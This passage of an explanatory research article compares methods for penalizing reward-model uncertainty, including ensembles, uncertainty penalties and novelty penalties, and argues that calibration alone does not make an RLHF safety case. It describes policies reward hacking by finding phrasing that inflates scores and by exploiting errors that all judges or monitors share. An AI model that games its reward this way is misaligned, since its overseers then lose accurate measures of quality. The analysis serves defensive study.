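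*RewardUQ* (2026) tested four methods of estimating reward uncertainty on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. On the two model sizes it examined for calibration, all four had similar errors, below 0.1 for preference probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds on them. The error for the bounds counts only bounds that are too narrow, so extremely wide bounds would score perfectly. No method was consistently best on a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The study, by design, did not train a policy against the reward models, so its results do not show which would resist reward hacking.

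Test accuracy can be just as uninformative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining a reward model on hacking behaviours that had already appeared did not prevent reward hacking. The original and retrained models had almost the same test accuracy (78.48% and 78.61%). Penalties that changed during training as new behaviours emerged worked better in both clinical counselling and creative writing.

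### Experiments with uncertainty penalties

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. They then trained a small language model against it, with a penalty for uncertain rewards. A second language model judged the small model's answers against GPT-4o's. The table gives the highest win rate and the training step when it occurred.

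| Reward model | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, average score | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, average minus variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Predicted mean with uncertainty penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The penalty delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. A penalty five times as large kept the policy from learning a stable strategy, much like the largest λ for model B.

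This is evidence for penalizing uncertainty, but not for calibrated variances in particular. Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much an answer's predicted reward distribution overlapped with those of other answers, which worked better than penalizing the predicted standard deviation.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalized unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems, and used the network's error on a new answer as the penalty. A language model then generated up to 512 answers to each test question, and the method selected the one with the best score. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

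| Test questions | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Other reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, generating more answers eventually made the selected answer much worse. The penalty reduced this decline on all three sets. On the two less familiar sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Yu and colleagues put the penalty and the rewards on a common scale but did not calibrate the penalty against actual errors, so a warning of unfamiliarity can be useful without being calibrated.

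Two other papers support this approach. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes an answer according to how far its features lie from those typical before reinforcement learning, much as the predictive variance in linear regression grows with distance from the data. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

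By contrast, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that cautious training on fixed data made reward hacking worse when the policy later trained on its own new answers. The policy quickly found answers that some reward models in an ensemble scored too highly but others did not. In that later stage, however, the policy maximized the ensemble's average score, so the result is not direct evidence against penalizing disagreement.

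### Errors that all the judges share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a search can inflate the average score of several reward models, or judges. If the error of this average has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the best-scoring of K answers exceeds its true quality on average by at most

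√(2v log K)

With v = 1, the bound is 3.0 for 100 answers, compared with 2.5 in the example of the hundred designs. For 10,000 answers it is only 4.3, so the error grows slowly when the answers come from a fixed distribution. In an adaptive search, where each new answer can depend on earlier scores, the bound holds only if the errors remain calibrated given everything the search has seen. A policy that has learned which phrases inflate the score breaks this condition.

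Adding judges reduces v only if their errors differ. With five judges, an error variance of 1 each and an average correlation of 0.6 between their errors, v is 0.68. Even with infinitely many judges, it would be 0.6. As with any ensemble, disagreement does not reveal an error that all the members share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing else in the scores can. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better.

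Distinguishing the two worlds requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. If the outside measure is noisy, its noise looks like another error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge from outside the ensemble, solve this problem.

### Replies in defence of calibration

One reply is that calibration is useful as a necessary condition for safety. If a model's predicted probabilities are wrong even on familiar inputs, there is little reason to trust them on unfamiliar ones. Hahami and colleagues' argument supports this for methods that use the size of the variance.

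Calibration is not strictly necessary for safety. A model that reports twice the correct standard deviation is miscalibrated, and its 90% intervals contain 99.9% of outcomes. This is wasteful but usually safe. The penalty used by Yu and colleagues helped even though it was not calibrated, and uncertainties of the wrong size can still rank cases correctly. Avoiding overconfidence matters most for safety, and a calibration score that penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally does not separate the dangerous error from the usually safe one.

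Defenders can also argue that calibration supports sound decisions within the tested range. This is true when the forecasts are calibrated for the decision being made and the inputs in use come from the tested distribution. A weather service that meets both conditions has good reason to rely on its probabilities. The argument applies to more than purely random inputs, because the inequality for K candidates also covers limited selection.

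The third reply is that accuracy, average loss and every other score computed on a test set also fail to measure performance on untested inputs, as models A and B illustrate. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer any of these scores to calibration, but calibration is still not a sufficient safety criterion. Calibration also carries a particular risk, because users may take a low stated uncertainty as evidence that an input is familiar, whereas test accuracy does not describe any single input.

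### What a safety case needs besides calibration

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Calibration can support one step of that argument, that the stated probabilities are right for inputs like those in the test. The case also has to specify which inputs the system may act on and how it recognizes inputs it should not act on. Vischia recommends a gate that filters out unfamiliar inputs, so that users trust predictions only within the data distribution. The developers need separate evidence that the gate works, since such filters have often failed on real images.

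If anyone selects inputs by their forecasts, the developers should check the selected cases separately. For the hundred designs, an engineer could repeat the search 20 times with new designs and measure the true value of each winner. The 90% intervals would miss all 20 values with a probability of 89%, compared with 10⁻²⁰ if they really had 90% coverage for winners. This audit needs only 20 measurements, but it requires a trustworthy measure of true value, and the developers have to repeat it when the search becomes stronger. They can also limit the search, for example with a KL penalty or quantilization, and have testers look for inputs on which the model is confident and wrong.

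The safety case also needs an estimate of the harm each kind of error would cause, enough data or other grounds to bound the rate of the most harmful errors, and a safe fallback for when the system warns or refuses. Rudner and Toner add that operators must understand when and why the uncertainty estimates may be unreliable. The same applies to the tools that produce the evidence, because a monitor or an automated judge is often a learned model too, and it may be wrong with high confidence about the unfamiliar behaviour it is supposed to detect.
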